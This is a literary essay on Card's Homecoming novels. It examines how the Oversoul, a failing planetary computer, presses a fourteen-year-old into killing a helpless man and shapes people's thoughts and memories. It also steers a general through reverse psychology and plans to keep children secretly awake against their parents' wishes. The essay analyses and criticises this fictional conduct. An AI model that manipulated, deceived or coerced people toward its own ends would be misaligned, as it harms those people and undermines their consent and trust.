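Nafai then puts on a holographic costume, like the disguises Gaballufix's soldiers had been wearing around the city, and it makes him look like the dead man. The costume fools Zdorab, Gaballufix's archivist, who hands over the Index and follows Nafai out of the city. Nafai wrestles him into submission and makes him swear to go into the desert and never see Basilica again. Zdorab has just lost a fight when he swears this, so his oath isn't consent. He loses his home because of the Index, just as Gaballufix lost his life because of it.

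Leaving Basilica doesn't free Nafai from the killing either, because the dead man's half-brother Elemak, his former wife Rasa, and their daughters Sevet and Kokor all join the expedition, as does Zdorab.

### The Oversoul's case

When the killing comes up in *The Ships of Earth* (1994), Rasa explains it by saying, "The Oversoul told him to." Elemak, who hates Nafai, remembers the justification as "the good of all". The killing also has practical reasons in the plot, since the party that the Oversoul has chosen needs the Index and Gaballufix will not part with it. He is also dangerous, with his war wagons and his plans for murder.

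Nafai agonises over the choice, and his reasons for refusing go back to his shock when Elemak shot a robber. Killing Gaballufix is much harder to justify because he is helpless. By the standard Nafai held at the start of the book, he has done something worse than his brother did. Elemak compares the two killings himself in *The Ships of Earth*, thinking that the man he killed was charging his caravan and was "not a drunkard lying in the street".

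The argument for killing Gaballufix needs three premises:

1. Harmony will destroy itself unless someone repairs the Oversoul, and the repair depends on getting the Index.
2. Nafai can't take the Index and escape with it while Gaballufix is alive.
3. The Oversoul, as guardian of the planet, has the right to ask someone to kill for this purpose.

It also assumes that killing one helpless man to save many others can be right. Many people would reject that outright, and so reject the argument. Even someone who accepts it has good reasons to doubt the other premises.

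Apart from the campaign for wagons, Nafai's only evidence of the danger is what the Oversoul tells him. The Oversoul is a computer that has lost part of its memory, and its prediction covers up to a thousand years.

The killing doesn't save Basilica. Rashgallivak, Volemak's former steward, takes over Gaballufix's soldiers and leads them to Rasa's door to carry off her daughters. Hushidh stops him by turning his men against him, and soon afterwards Moozh captures the city. So if the death did any good, it was through the voyage to Earth, whose result nobody in Basilica could have predicted.

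The size of the danger makes the forecast harder to use. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred million people will be alive on Harmony when the war comes. Counting lives alone, killing one man is then worthwhile if it improves their chance of survival by more than one in a hundred million. Nobody can estimate the effect of a single death that precisely over a thousand years, least of all a failing computer. Nafai should be more suspicious of this reasoning because it would also justify killing almost anyone who got in the Oversoul's way, including Zdorab if he had refused to hand over the Index.

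**Other means.** Nafai gets the Index by looking like Gaballufix, and Zdorab would presumably have been just as easy to fool if the real Gaballufix had been asleep in the street. Nafai could have tied Gaballufix up. Killing him gives the brothers time, because a living Gaballufix would wake up, find the Index gone and send soldiers after them. That danger is serious, since one of the four brothers can't walk and their parents would probably be the next targets.

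Gaballufix is one of the people on whom the Oversoul's blocks no longer work well, as his campaign for wagons shows, so it could not count on gaining time in its usual way, by making him forget. This is the best argument for killing him, because it makes the killing the safest way to get the Index, though not the only one.

The Oversoul's right to ask Nafai to kill seems doubtful. Its founders never asked it to stop murderers, and it is hard to see why they would have let it choose who should die. Nafai is fourteen and has prayed to it all his life. The Oversoul also has an interest in the death, which helps it get repaired, and we would expect a human judge with such an interest to step aside. It could reply that the planet's survival depends on its own, but the only evidence for that is its own forecast.

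### Nephi and Laban

Card took the scene from the Book of Mormon, where Nephi finds Laban drunk in Jerusalem. In 1 Nephi 4, Nephi draws Laban's sword and feels "constrained by the Spirit" to kill him. He objects that he has never shed blood, and he shrinks from doing it. The Spirit tells him that the Lord has delivered Laban into his hands. Nephi recalls that Laban tried to kill him, stole his family's property and would not obey God. The Spirit then repeats the command, explaining that it is better for one man to perish than for a nation to "dwindle and perish in unbelief".

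Nephi completes the argument himself in the verses that follow in the church's text. He remembers God's promise that his descendants will prosper if they keep the commandments. He reasons that they can't keep the law of Moses without having it, and that the law is engraved on the brass plates. So he kills Laban to get the plates for them.

Card keeps nearly all of this, including the failed purchase, the drunk victim, the reluctant killer, the deceived servant and the servant's oath. He also resolves two practical problems. Nephi puts on Laban's clothes after beheading him, and readers have wondered about the blood. Smith points out that in Card's version the street slopes downhill, so most of the blood pours away from the body. The holographic costume solves the other problem, since borrowed clothes alone might not have let a young man pass for Laban in front of Laban's own servant.

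The biggest change from Nephi's story is who gives the command. A believer can accept that God knows what will happen to Nephi's descendants, but the Oversoul has to estimate such outcomes. The Oversoul also needs the Index for itself, while God gains nothing from the brass plates.

Even the claim that God delivered the victim means something different on Harmony. Some Latter-day Saint commentators connect that claim with Exodus 21, which treats a killing differently if the killer did not lie in wait and God delivered the man into his hand. Nephi came across Laban without planning to, so on this reading he isn't a murderer under the law he lived by. Nafai doesn't lie in wait for Gaballufix either, but the Oversoul watches the city by satellite and can influence people's thoughts, so it could have arranged the meeting. The story doesn't require this, since Gaballufix could have got drunk on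 his own, but Nafai can't rule it out.

Other Latter-day Saint readings justify the killing of Laban on different grounds:

- Its purpose. Bassett, in *It Is Better That One Man Should Perish Than That a Nation*, quotes L. Lionel Kendrick, who wrote in the church's magazine *Ensign* in 1993 that nations perish without scriptures just as people do. The plates mattered so much, in Kendrick's view, that the Lord commanded Nephi to kill for them.
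- Ancient law. Welch and Parker (1999), in *Better That One Man Perish*, approach the Spirit's words as a legal justification. They add that few legal historians know the point even today and that Joseph Smith had no way of knowing it.
- The atonement. Book of Mormon Online's *It is Better That One Man Should Perish* includes a note by Alan Miner, who wonders whether the Spirit was reminding Nephi that Christ would die for everyone.

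Kendrick's defence carries over to the novel fairly well, because the Index also preserves a people's memory, but the other two defences don't. Whatever Smith knew about ancient law, he knew the Gospel of John, in which the high priest Caiaphas argues for Jesus's death by saying that one man should die so that the whole nation does not perish. His argument shows how easily the principle can be misused. Christians also believe that Jesus gave up his own life, whereas Laban and Gaballufix were killed without their consent.

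### Who is responsible?

According to Little, Brown's blurb for *The Call of Earth*, the Oversoul has "caused Nafai, a teenage boy, to commit murder". "Caused" is a strange word to combine with "commit", because committing murder requires a decision, and Nafai didn't make one if the Oversoul moved him the way a hand moves a knife.

Smith argues that Nafai chose to kill, because the Oversoul limits its interventions so that they never interfere with human freedom or moral responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the blocks, but it is more plausible for the killing, since Nafai knows what he is doing and who will die, and he has time to object.

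But the Oversoul doesn't need to force Nafai. It can hear each objection as he thinks of it, whereas a human adviser would have to guess, and it can keep answering until he has none left. It could also send him a feeling of certainty that he takes for his own. He already has his father's instructions to bring back the Index, and very few boys of fourteen would resist all of this pressure.

Nafai does later learn to refuse the Oversoul. In *Earthfall* (1995), he won't go along with one of its plans, and it has to try to persuade his wife Luet instead. The Oversoul apparently can't make him obey, or chooses not to, which suggests that he could also have refused when it urged him to kill, though with much more difficulty.

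Luet tells the Oversoul that people will blame her and Nafai for that later plan. She expects them to say "you're just a computer" and could not have understood how humans would feel, whereas she and Nafai did understand and should have refused. This is a sensible rule for adults, but if it applied to Nafai at fourteen, the Oversoul could pass the guilt for any killing to whichever child it persuaded.

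Two parties can both be to blame for a killing without dividing a fixed amount of blame between them. If a gang leader talks a boy into a killing, we blame the leader as much as if he had done it himself. We blame the boy too, though less than we would an adult. The same seems right for Nafai and the Oversoul. Nafai is responsible for killing a man he knew to be helpless, and the Oversoul is responsible for wanting it done and for choosing someone so young to do it. If a computer can't be guilty of anything, that is a reason not to let it ask for killings, because nobody would answer for its part in them.

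Rasa seems to hold something like both views. In *The Ships of Earth* she cites the Oversoul's command to explain what her son did. Later the same day, when Elemak mentions that Nafai has been cleared of killing Gaballufix, she answers, "He's been cleared of nothing."

### Good intentions and lasting guilt

In that novel Elemak plans to kill Nafai under a law of the desert, and he is pleased that he can do it "on exactly the same pretext". Anyone can claim to be killing for the good of all. Elemak's claim is false because he wants to get rid of a rival, whereas Nafai believed his. But if the killer's sincere motive is the only difference between a murder and a justified killing, then telling them apart depends on something nobody else can see.

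The science fiction writer John Kessel has criticised Card on this point in *Creating the Innocent Killer* (2004), which discusses *Ender's Game* and its sequel *Speaker for the Dead* rather than the Homecoming novels. Ender Wiggin is a gifted, bullied child whom the military trains to fight an alien species. He kills two other boys in fights without knowing that they have died, and later exterminates the aliens in what he thinks is a simulation. Kessel argues that Card arranges all this so that Ender can kill and stay innocent, because in these books only intentions count. In a 2009 postscript, Kessel agrees that intentions matter when we judge people but objects to the idea that nothing else does.

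Nafai fits much of Kessel's pattern. Like Ender, he is young, gifted and resented, and he kills reluctantly for the sake of a whole world. But Card doesn't keep the facts from Nafai as he does from Ender. Nafai knows that Gaballufix is real and that the blow will kill him, and Gaballufix isn't attacking him at the time.

Nafai also never really forgives himself. Card added this guilt to the story, as 1 Nephi 4 describes Nephi's reluctance before the killing but no regret after it. The guilt can serve as a reply to Kessel, because Card would have no reason to let it last if good intentions were enough to make an act innocent.

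Ender feels terrible too, and Kessel counts remorse as part of the pattern because it reassures readers that the killer is good and keeps their sympathy on him rather than the dead. Ender, he writes, even "gets credit for feeling bad about it." Smith approves of the same feature of Card's fiction and calls it moral sacrifice, in which a hero accepts guilt for the good of others. He quotes Card's novel *Treason*, where the ultimate sacrifice is "willingly bearing the penalty for your own actions."

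Nafai's guilt therefore shows that Card takes the killing seriously, but not that Card thinks it was wrong. The other characters' comments in the opening chapter of *The Ships of Earth* are more revealing. Shedemei, who resents the whole expedition, brings up the killing as a warning about what the men might do, yet she also calls Nafai "probably the nicest of this group". Elemak jealously believes that his wife, Eiadh, admires Nafai more because of it. He is also the only character in the chapter who dwells on how helpless Gaballufix was, and he is planning a murder at the time.

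## Moozh and Elemak resist

Moozh and Elemak both resist the Oversoul, but it gets what it needs from them. Gaballufix's death leaves Basilica without a strongman, and in *The Call of Earth* (1993) the Gorayni general Moozh, a far abler one, takes the city. Moozh can feel the Oversoul's interference and habitually does the opposite of what it urges. Elemak hardly hears the Oversoul, but he hates its plan, which has taken away his city and his trade.

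### How Moozh takes Basilica

Moozh's formal name is Vozmuzhalnoy Vozmozhno, and only Plod, his lieutenant and dearest friend, dares to use the nickname to his face. When *The Call of Earth* opens, Moozh has just woken from a nightmare and Plod is holding his hand. In the dream, furry flying creatures and rats a metre long swarm around a man and touch him. Then thousands of people come to kiss him and the one flying creature and one rat that have stayed with him. Plod decides that the man is the Imperator, the Gorayni ruler, and that Moozh's horror shows he has some evil to purge. Moozh does despise the Imperator, but he carefully hides this from his friends, including Plod, who is the Imperator's spy.

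Moozh's nightmare seems to be one of the dreams from Earth that Nafai's party are also having, so he apparently receives such signals about as well as the people the Oversoul has chosen.

When Smelost, a Basilican guard, comes to Moozh's camp to ask for help, Moozh takes the opportunity to have Plod killed. Smelost, who has come to believe in Moozh's strategy, takes the blame and dies shouting for Gaballufix and against the Imperator. This gives the Gorayni a quarrel with Basilica, and Moozh takes only a thousand soldiers across the desert to pursue it.

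In Basilica, Hushidh has just turned Rashgallivak's soldiers against him, and with nobody in command they riot. Moozh arrives in time to help the city guard restore order, and stays. He needs a respectable local to rule through, so he offers Nafai the consulship. Nafai refuses and invites him to join the expedition to Earth instead. Moozh then decides to marry Hushidh, but her mother, a holy woman whom the Oversoul has ordered back from the desert, stops the wedding by announcing that Moozh is the father of both Hushidh and Luet. His soldiers then escort Nafai's party out of the city with wives and supplies, as the Oversoul had wanted all along.

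### Defiance as a way of being steered

Moozh worked out long ago that something like a god was watching over Harmony, as Steven Brandt explains in a Goodreads review. Whenever he thought about conquest he found it hard to concentrate, and he trained himself to push on with the thought instead of letting it go. (Little, Brown's blurb says he doesn't believe in any gods. This can only mean that he worships none, since nobody makes a practice of defying something he thinks is imaginary.)

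Moozh's resistance works at first. The Oversoul tries to keep him from the forbidden technology that wins him his army, and it fails. But Moozh is in effect following a rule of doing whatever the god makes it hard to think about, and the Oversoul learns the rule. From then on, it gets him to do what it wants by trying to make him forget the idea.

Some invented numbers show why his defiance gives him no protection. Suppose the Oversoul wants somebody to attack a city.

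| | Chance of attacking if the Oversoul urges it | Chance of attacking if the Oversoul discourages it |
|---|---|---|
| An obedient believer | 90% | 10% |
| Moozh | 10% | 90% |
| A general who ignores the Oversoul | 60% | 60% |

The Oversoul urges the believer to attack, and gets its attack nine times in ten. It discourages Moozh, and also gets its attack nine times in ten. Its hold over a person is the difference between the two columns,

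$$\left|P(\text{attack} \mid \text{urged}) - P(\text{attack} \mid \text{discouraged})\right|,$$

which is 0.8 for both the believer and Moozh, and zero for the third general. It makes no difference which column is larger, provided that the Oversoul knows. A teenager who always does the reverse of what his parents advise is in the same position once they notice.

If Moozh saw through the trick, he could start doing what the Oversoul suggests. But the Oversoul can read his mind, so it would soon notice and go back to suggesting what it wanted. In the simplest version of this contest, which game theorists call matching pennies, two players each show a coin. One wins if the faces match, and the other wins if they differ. Against an opponent who can spot any pattern, the best a player can do is toss the coin. If Moozh tossed a coin before each attack, the Oversoul's promptings would have no effect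 on him, but he would be choosing his wars at random, which would defeat the purpose of his rebellion.

### What Moozh would need

To escape the Oversoul and still run a sensible war, Moozh would have to act like the general in the last row. He would decide about Basilica based on its walls and guards, without obeying or defying the fog in his head. This is harder than defiance, because the fog affects the reasoning he would have to use. He could write his orders before the fog came on, give them to an officer who can't hear the Oversoul, and tell the officer to hold him to them. But he would have to trust that officer, and his closest friend turned out to be a spy.

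To thwart the Oversoul, Moozh would need a way to learn its aims apart from its promptings. Instead, he assumes that whatever it discourages must harm its plans, which lets the Oversoul shape his beliefs about those plans by choosing what to discourage.

Moozh might have suspected from his own record that the god he defied wasn't trying to stop him. If a god who wanted to stop him could spoil half his campaigns, he would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand tries, so ten straight victories should make him wonder whether the god was trying. But he would have the same record if the god were too weak to stop him, and the Oversoul was in fact getting weaker.

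Even ignoring the Oversoul completely might not have been enough, because it can influence a man's circumstances as well as his thoughts. An ambitious general who finds a rich city rioting will probably take it without any prompting. According to TV Tropes, the Oversoul pushed the heroes into some of their worst blunders to further its plan. The site doesn't list them, but Hushidh's mistake with the soldiers would fit.

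Kirkus Reviews sums up the ending by saying that Moozh, willingly or not, has always served the Oversoul. He has certainly been useful to it, but he never agreed to serve, and he wanted to do much of what he did for it anyway. After the wedding fails, he conquers the Gorayni, which his contempt for the Imperator gave him plenty of reason to do. Basilica falls in a later invasion and its people scatter across Harmony, as the Oversoul's fallback plan required.

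### An argument with Nafai

Moozh makes his best objection in a conversation with Nafai that several reviewers consider the high point of the book. Nafai insists that the Oversoul has never lied to him, because everything it promised has come true. Moozh answers, "Or it has made you forget the ones that didn't come true." Travis Bow quotes much of the conversation on Goodreads.

Nafai admits that he can't refute Moozh's story, in which the Oversoul endlessly deceives him, because it would explain all the same facts. But he thinks people have to stop doubting at some point and act, so he will act on the story he loves, in which death and suffering serve some good. Bow calls this treating God as a working hypothesis, which a believer chooses by preference from several that fit the evidence equally well.

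That can be a reasonable way for someone to run his own life. It is a weaker basis for taking other people across a desert and then to another planet, when they don't love the story and will suffer just as much if it is false. The claim that the two stories fit the facts equally well also has a problem. Nafai says, "Those who follow the Oversoul willingly are never lied to," which seems to admit that others may be. Moozh is one of those others, and when he learns about his daughters, he loses the contest with the Oversoul but gets good evidence that he was right about its methods.

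Many readers like Moozh. Nicholas Kotar, another Goodreads reviewer, calls him "kind of the hero of the entire book" and finds Nafai sanctimonious by comparison. He also complains that the Oversoul treats people like livestock. But Card makes the Oversoul's best critic a man who murders village headmen and has his closest friend killed, so readers can admire his argument and still be glad to see him beaten.

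### Elemak's grievance

Moozh can defy the Oversoul only because he hears it so well. Elemak mostly ignores it. In *The Call of Earth* it sends him one dream, in which Volemak's sons return to Basilica to find wives, and the brothers then go. Otherwise it moves him mainly by changing his circumstances, as when an army sends him away from the city.

Elemak has a strong case against the Oversoul. At twenty-four he was a successful caravan leader and heir to his father's business. Then his father gave the business up because of a vision that Elemak could not check. His younger half-brother, Nafai, beheaded his older half-brother, Gaballufix, and said the Oversoul had told him to do it. Elemak is now an exile from the city where he meant to make his name, and the people whose faith put him there need him to keep them alive. "Only Elemak has the skill to survive," Shedemei says in *The Ships of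 Earth* (1994), and Rasa can reply only that the others will learn.

Elemak shows Rasa how to tie down a tent and holds the rope while she makes the knot, though he could easily do it alone, so that she will feel she has achieved something. When he warns her that life in the desert is dangerous and brutal, he speaks of "what you've all chosen for us". Rasa interrupts to say that the Oversoul chose it. Her correction doesn't help her side of the argument, because Elemak's point is that he didn't choose this life himself.

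According to TV Tropes, the Oversoul later admits that Elemak would have been its first choice as leader if it could have trusted him not to take over the expedition for his own purposes. He lost the position because of something the Oversoul only predicted he would do, which most people would think unfair. The wiki also gives this rejection as the main reason he became Nafai's sworn enemy, so the prediction helped to make itself true.

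The Oversoul had some evidence to support passing over Elemak as leader. Rasa says that "stupid and vile decisions" brought him and Mebbekew on the journey. When she tells Elemak that he hasn't been cleared of anything either, his face hardens and flushes. A leader who can't be trusted with fifteen other people in a desert is a serious risk. The Oversoul could have been right to pass him over and still have owed him something for what he lost, such as an honest explanation or a way to go home.

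### What he does with it

On the third night in the desert, Rasa asks for Elemak's help with a new rule. She says that with only eight couples, they can't keep Basilica's one-year marriages, and every marriage will have to be permanent. She knows he is afraid of losing his wife, Eiadh, and uses that fear. He asks whether the rule is important enough to kill for.

Elemak's reasoning is sound up to a point. A caravan can't imprison anyone, and flogging someone would slow it down. A fine would take away something the offender needs or would resent losing. Elemak has clearly enforced such rules before, since he says the hardest part is explaining to a man's widow and children why he didn't come home. But he proposes to kill only the unfaithful wives, because the group can spare a woman more easily than a man.

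Rasa tells Elemak that killing is "the very thing that I most fear" and that she will think of something else. As soon as he leaves her tent, he decides that she "has already consented to the justification". He plans to execute Nafai once he breaks the rule with Eiadh, whom Nafai once loved and who now admires him. Although Elemak resents other people for choosing on his behalf, he has invented Rasa's agreement to the death of her own son.

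By the end of the novel Elemak has given up on legal pretexts. He and Mebbekew lie in wait for Nafai with bows, and Nafai knowingly walks into the ambush, trusting the cloak of the starmaster to heal him. (TV Tropes puts this at the climax of *The Call of Earth*, but Nafai doesn't have the cloak until the third book.) In *Earthfall* Elemak holds children hostage so that their parents won't dare oppose him, though the children have had even less say in the journey than he has.

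Elemak also swears loyalty to Volemak to end the fighting, but everyone knows he will keep his word only while Volemak lives. One Goodreads reviewer complained in October 2024 that Elemak's shenanigans got old and that nobody ever learned anything from them. The repetition weakens the series, because after enough murder plots readers stop asking whether he had good reason to resist in the first place.

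### The other unwilling travellers

At most six of the sixteen adults choose the journey. Rasa names herself, Nafai, Luet and Hushidh as choosing it, and the count also includes Volemak and Issib, who are already waiting at the camp. Barnes & Noble's description of *The Ships of Earth* says that Elemak, Rasa's two daughters and the daughters' husbands "have been forced against their will".

Mebbekew leaves behind a minor acting career and a long string of seductions. Sevet and Kokor were both singers in Basilica until Kokor found her husband, Obring, in bed with Sevet and hit Sevet in the throat, destroying her voice. Card makes it hard to take their side. In the opening chapter of *The Call of Earth*, Kokor stands on stage envying her sister's audiences and telling herself that Sevet is too fat to watch. In one honest moment she thinks, "What a liar I am, even when I'm talking only to myself!"

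Obring is on the journey because he is married to Kokor. Sevet's husband Vas, Mebbekew's wife Dol, and Eiadh are also there because of their marriages. Rasa counts their marriage contracts as one of the "choices that got them into this". But agreeing to spend a year with an actor doesn't commit someone to a lifetime with him on another planet.

Rasa intends to keep the new marriage rule from most of the group until they reach Volemak's camp, when it will be too late to turn back. Her reasons are that the colony can't succeed without them and that they will die if they go home, since the Oversoul has shown that Basilica is going to be destroyed. The people most likely to turn back are also the least likely to believe this, so she thinks she has to deceive them to save their lives.

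Rasa's second reason for deceiving the others is serious, because the city does fall. But the Oversoul wanted the people of Basilica to scatter, and had been steering Moozh, the general who captured it. Brandt points out that the women would never have left their beloved city if Moozh had not come. The Oversoul therefore partly caused the danger that Rasa uses to justify the deception.

### Shedemei and Zdorab

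Shedemei has no quarrel with anyone and no marriage to keep her with the group. She "had never agreed to join this half-mad expedition" and had only arranged a cargo of seeds and embryos as a favour to Rasa, her old teacher. Early in the journey she thinks she could be back in Basilica by nightfall. She stays because nobody else would know how to revive the species on the camels, or which of them to revive first. She considers the work beneath her ("It's not science, it's agriculture"), which makes staying all the more galling.

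Shedemei also suspects that Rasa brought her to even up the numbers of men and women. She asks whether Rasa would have brought her if Nafai hadn't happened to drag Zdorab out of the city. Rasa takes a long time to answer, then says the Oversoul chose Shedemei for her skills. Both explanations could be true, because the Oversoul needs a geneticist and also needs everyone to have children.

Shedemei agrees to marry Zdorab, whom she has never met, provided that she won't have to compete every year to keep him. Her condition helps bring about the rule of permanent marriage, but she is furious when Rasa proposes to hide the rule from the others. They are free people, she says, and should be able to turn back if they want to. "No, they aren't," says Rasa. Shedemei believes that people have a right to choose even their own destruction, and that freedom is what makes survival worthwhile. She tells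 Rasa, "you are not the Oversoul," and rides ahead.

Shedemei expects Zdorab to be "a tedious stupid weakling", but he is a gay man on a planet where that is dangerous, and he has learned to stay safe by being quiet and useful. He tells her this when she confronts him about their marriage, and they become one of the closest couples in the group. By the end of the series she has a better job than the one she lost, looking after the life of a whole planet.

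Neither Zdorab nor Shedemei had much choice in this. Zdorab was keeping an oath that Nafai had forced him to swear. According to TV Tropes, he finds that he doesn't really mind sleeping with his wife once they both realise they have to marry. Until they have children, Shedemei is an outsider among the other women, who are all mothers. People often come to like a life they can't leave. Their contentment is real, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen that life or that it was right to take the choice away.

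Readers disagree about how well Card handles Zdorab. On Goodreads, Frank R. calls Card's ability to write a gay character "abysmal" and thinks the novel offers Zdorab a sort of religious redemption through fatherhood, though he grants that Card treats the character lovingly. Nolan, another reviewer there, found the portrait impressively sensitive. Both can be right, because Card clearly respects Zdorab but fits him into a plan that requires everyone to marry and have children.

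### Who gets the good arguments

Shedemei, a sympathetic character, does raise a sound objection. She is honest, even about her own bad temper, and the plot never shows that she was wrong about freedom. But she aims the objection at Rasa, and telling her "You are not the Oversoul" leaves open the possibility that the Oversoul would be entitled to deceive people for their own good. Her argument applies to the Oversoul too, though Card leaves the reader to draw this conclusion. If people have a right to risk their own destruction, a computer that hides the risks from them violates that right at least as much as an old teacher does.

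Shedemei objects to the Oversoul's plan but carries on with the journey, as do Luet and Hushidh when they later turn against parts of it. Only Moozh, a conqueror, and Elemak, who keeps trying to kill his brother, act on their objections. Mebbekew and Kokor mostly want their old pleasures back. Card partly inherited this arrangement from the Book of Mormon, where the rebellious brothers are wicked, and he improved on it by giving Elemak real skill and a real loss.

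The story lacks a decent person who refuses the Oversoul. None of the sixteen hears what it wants, decides that it has no right to ask, and goes home. Shedemei comes closest, since she knows the way home and thinks about taking it, but Card has loaded her camels with living things that will die without her.

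## Luet and Hushidh turn from worship to refusal

At the start of *Earthfall* (1995), Luet refuses an instruction from the Oversoul. Unlike Moozh and Elemak, who never loved the Oversoul, Luet has served it since childhood, and her sister Hushidh grew up worshipping it beside her.

### The goddess of the lake

The women of Basilica worship the Oversoul as a goddess and have a hidden lake that men may not enter. When Nafai enters it, Luet stops them from putting him to death. They listen to her because she is the Waterseer. She already held that title as a child no older than her daughter Chveya is in *Earthfall*, and the women took messages from her even then.

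Men worship more roughly, as Nafai does when he slaps himself and offers up the pain. According to TV Tropes, the men of Basilica regard true belief in the Oversoul as women's territory. Nafai's prayers suggest that this is an exaggeration, but Volemak is certainly unusual in giving up his business because of a vision. His faith lasts through the exile that follows, except for one lapse on the trek. Smith describes this episode, which is based on 1 Nephi, and says that Volemak's claim to lead weakens along with his faith. Nafai helps to restore his father's authority by asking him where to hunt. Volemak can hardly lead without his faith, since it is the only reason he can give for taking these people into a desert.

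After learning that the Oversoul is a computer, Luet and Hushidh stop believing that it is divine, but they still trust it. Years later, Hushidh still calls it "Holy One" in her thoughts and thinks of it as female. Looking back over the journey, Luet reckons that it has led them reasonably well, since they have children and nobody has died.

Knowing that the Oversoul is a computer changes what Luet and Hushidh can say to it. A woman who believes a goddess has given her a hard command can pray for the strength to obey or wonder whether she misheard, but Luet can tell the computer that its plan is bad. She also knows that its understanding is limited, because it can't explain the dreams people are receiving from Earth.

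The women probably lose as much by leaving Basilica as by learning the truth. They no longer have the lake, or the city where a Waterseer could overrule a crowd. Smith thinks Card defends the Book of Mormon's male-centred outlook here by suggesting that nomadic life more or less requires men to rule. Luet also has less to do as a prophet, because the Oversoul chose most of the party for their ability to hear it themselves.

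Oddly, Hushidh never connects her thoughts about computers with the Oversoul, a computer that she knows has "bent and manipulated" all their lives. Computers bore her, and she suspects that men like them because computers, unlike women and children, can be completely controlled. She thinks that when one of her children is stubborn, her husband Issib looks for the error in the child's programming, whereas she sees a soul inventing itself.

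### A missing cord

In the opening chapter of *Earthfall*, "Quarreling with God", Hushidh is the first to notice that something is wrong. While the party strips parts from the old starships to get one of them ready, she watches Luet and Chveya carry lunch aboard and sees the thick cord of light that joins mother and daughter. Then she realises that the cord between Luet and herself has almost gone. The sisters haven't quarrelled. As foundlings in Rasa's school, each was the only relative the other knew, and their tie was the one great certainty of Hushidh's life.

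Hushidh asks Nafai about it. He says perhaps he hasn't noticed anything, and she concludes that he has noticed and won't tell her. She then confronts Luet, who greets her as sweetly as ever and says nothing is going on. When Hushidh warns her that whatever she is plotting isn't worth it, Luet is stricken, because she hadn't known the tie was fading. Luet begs her sister to mend it, as Hushidh once broke the loyalty of Rashgallivak's soldiers.

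Hushidh has no way to make people care for each other. She could turn the soldiers against Rashgallivak with a few well-chosen words because they never much wanted to follow him. When Luet insists that "It will not happen" and runs off up a ladder, Hushidh works out that the Oversoul has asked her sister for something terrible.

She then discovers, in a moment and without argument, that she has no strong loyalty to the Oversoul, and that "mere suspicion had dissolved" whatever she had. She had remained loyal despite knowing that the Oversoul was a machine and that it had manipulated her, but a threat to Luet ends that loyalty. Some of this may be hurt pride, because one of her first questions is why the Oversoul left her out of the plan.

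Hushidh's loyalty to the Oversoul may never have been strong. Her gift shows her ties between people, and the Oversoul isn't a person, so perhaps she had never had a cord to it that she could examine. She had also never had to choose between her god and her sister. In that respect she resembles Rashgallivak's soldiers, who followed him until somebody gave them a reason to stop.

Hushidh tells the Oversoul to leave her sister alone and gets no reply. She resolves to stop the plan if it is as bad as she fears, though she doesn't yet know what it is.

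### The Oversoul's arithmetic

Almost everyone will spend the voyage in suspended animation. The Oversoul wants Nafai and Luet to stay awake in secret for all ten years, keep a dozen of the older children awake with them, and train those children to build a colony. These children will be nearly grown when they land, while the children of Elemak's supporters will be as small as when they left.

It calls its reasoning "elementary mathematics". The party will split, it says, and when that happens the two sides will look like this:

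| | Elemak's side | Nafai's side |
|---|---|---|
| Men it counts as fighters | Elemak, Mebbekew, Obring, Vas | Nafai |
| Men it discounts | none | Volemak (too old), Issib (too frail), Zdorab (uncertain) |
| Sons | 8 | 9 |

The two sides have about the same number of boys, so the danger comes from the men. If everyone sleeps, the eldest children will be about eight when they land, and for the next ten years Nafai will face four "strong and brutal" men more or less alone. Under the plan, the children live those ten years during the voyage, while Elemak is unconscious. If half of the dozen children are boys, Nafai will land on Earth with six youths on his side.

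This argument is serious, and Luet first answers that the cloak of the starmaster will protect Nafai, who will protect the rest of them. The Oversoul asks what will happen when Nafai is old, but by then his sons will have grown up too, whether or not anyone stays awake on the ship. It then says that Elemak will strike soon, before the children are old enough to matter, but the cloak should be most useful then. Elemak and Mebbekew have been fairly cooperative ever since Nafai got it. The Oversoul's argument depends on the cloak failing within the next ten years, and the Oversoul doesn't show that it will.

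The count also leaves out every woman and girl, which is strange for a computer that spent so long speaking to Basilica through its women. Half of the adults are women, including Hushidh, who once brought down the leader of a band of soldiers by talking to his men. Eiadh, who the Oversoul must assume will side with her husband Elemak, eventually sides with Nafai. The Oversoul also dismisses Volemak, its most faithful male follower, agreeing with Luet that he is too old to matter.

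### What Luet says against it

Luet answers by sarcastically acting out the morning after landing, saying "oops" repeatedly as she breaks the news to the other parents. In this scene, Hushidh's daughter Dza, who was eight when Hushidh went to sleep, is now eighteen and married to Padarok, the seventeen-year-old only son of Shedemei and Zdorab. Luet says that she and Nafai raised him for his parents and were sure nobody would mind.

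Luet's joke reflects several objections to the plan. She and Nafai would be stealing the oldest children of the people who trust them most. Those parents wouldn't feel the ten years pass, but no apology could give those years back. The plan would also wrong Eiadh, Kokor, Sevet and Dol, whose children would get none of the training and would still be small when they landed in a colony run by their former playmates. Everyone would have a reason to hate Luet and Nafai, and no one would trust them again.

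She also thinks the plan would bring about the split it is meant to prepare for. The Oversoul has treated that split as certain, but Luet says it will come only if Nafai fails to hold everyone together, which he could hardly hope to do after such a betrayal. If the party did break up, the others would always be sure that the secret was the only reason.

The Oversoul concedes there will be "some resentment" but expects its trusted friends to understand before long. It offers to tell everyone the idea was its own, but Luet is sure they will blame her and Nafai anyway.

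Neither of them considers asking the parents. Six of the adults whose children Luet expects to steal are friends of the Oversoul, and she could tell them about the danger before launch and let them decide. Someone might let the secret slip to Elemak, which is a serious risk. But if these parents would agree, there is no need to take their children without consent, and if they would refuse, the Oversoul is wrong about how well they will understand afterwards.

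Luet also says little about what the children would want. Dza and the others would spend the rest of their childhood inside a ship, with their parents unreachable a few rooms away. Only a dozen of them would be awake, so they would have few people to fall in love with. Luet assumes that Dza will have married by the time they land.

### Chveya at the door

When Luet says that people will think she and Nafai should have refused, the Oversoul answers that perhaps she should, but she won't. Luet says that she has already refused and is refusing again. The Oversoul replies that she has refused only with her mouth and mind, and that Hushidh has seen that in her heart she is getting ready to obey.

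Chveya then asks through the door whom her mother is talking to. Luet says she was talking to herself in a dream and sends her back to bed. But Chveya has heard everything, because the Oversoul woke her to listen. The Oversoul expects Chveya to raise the plan with Nafai, since Luet won't discuss it with him and he won't listen to the Oversoul.

When Luet tells the Oversoul to leave her children alone, it replies that they are people in their own right and that she didn't complain when it had the same kind of relationship with her at that age. She was even delighted when Chveya began to have dreams from the Keeper of Earth. The reply is a good one, because Luet can't object to all contact between children and unseen powers without rejecting most of her own history.

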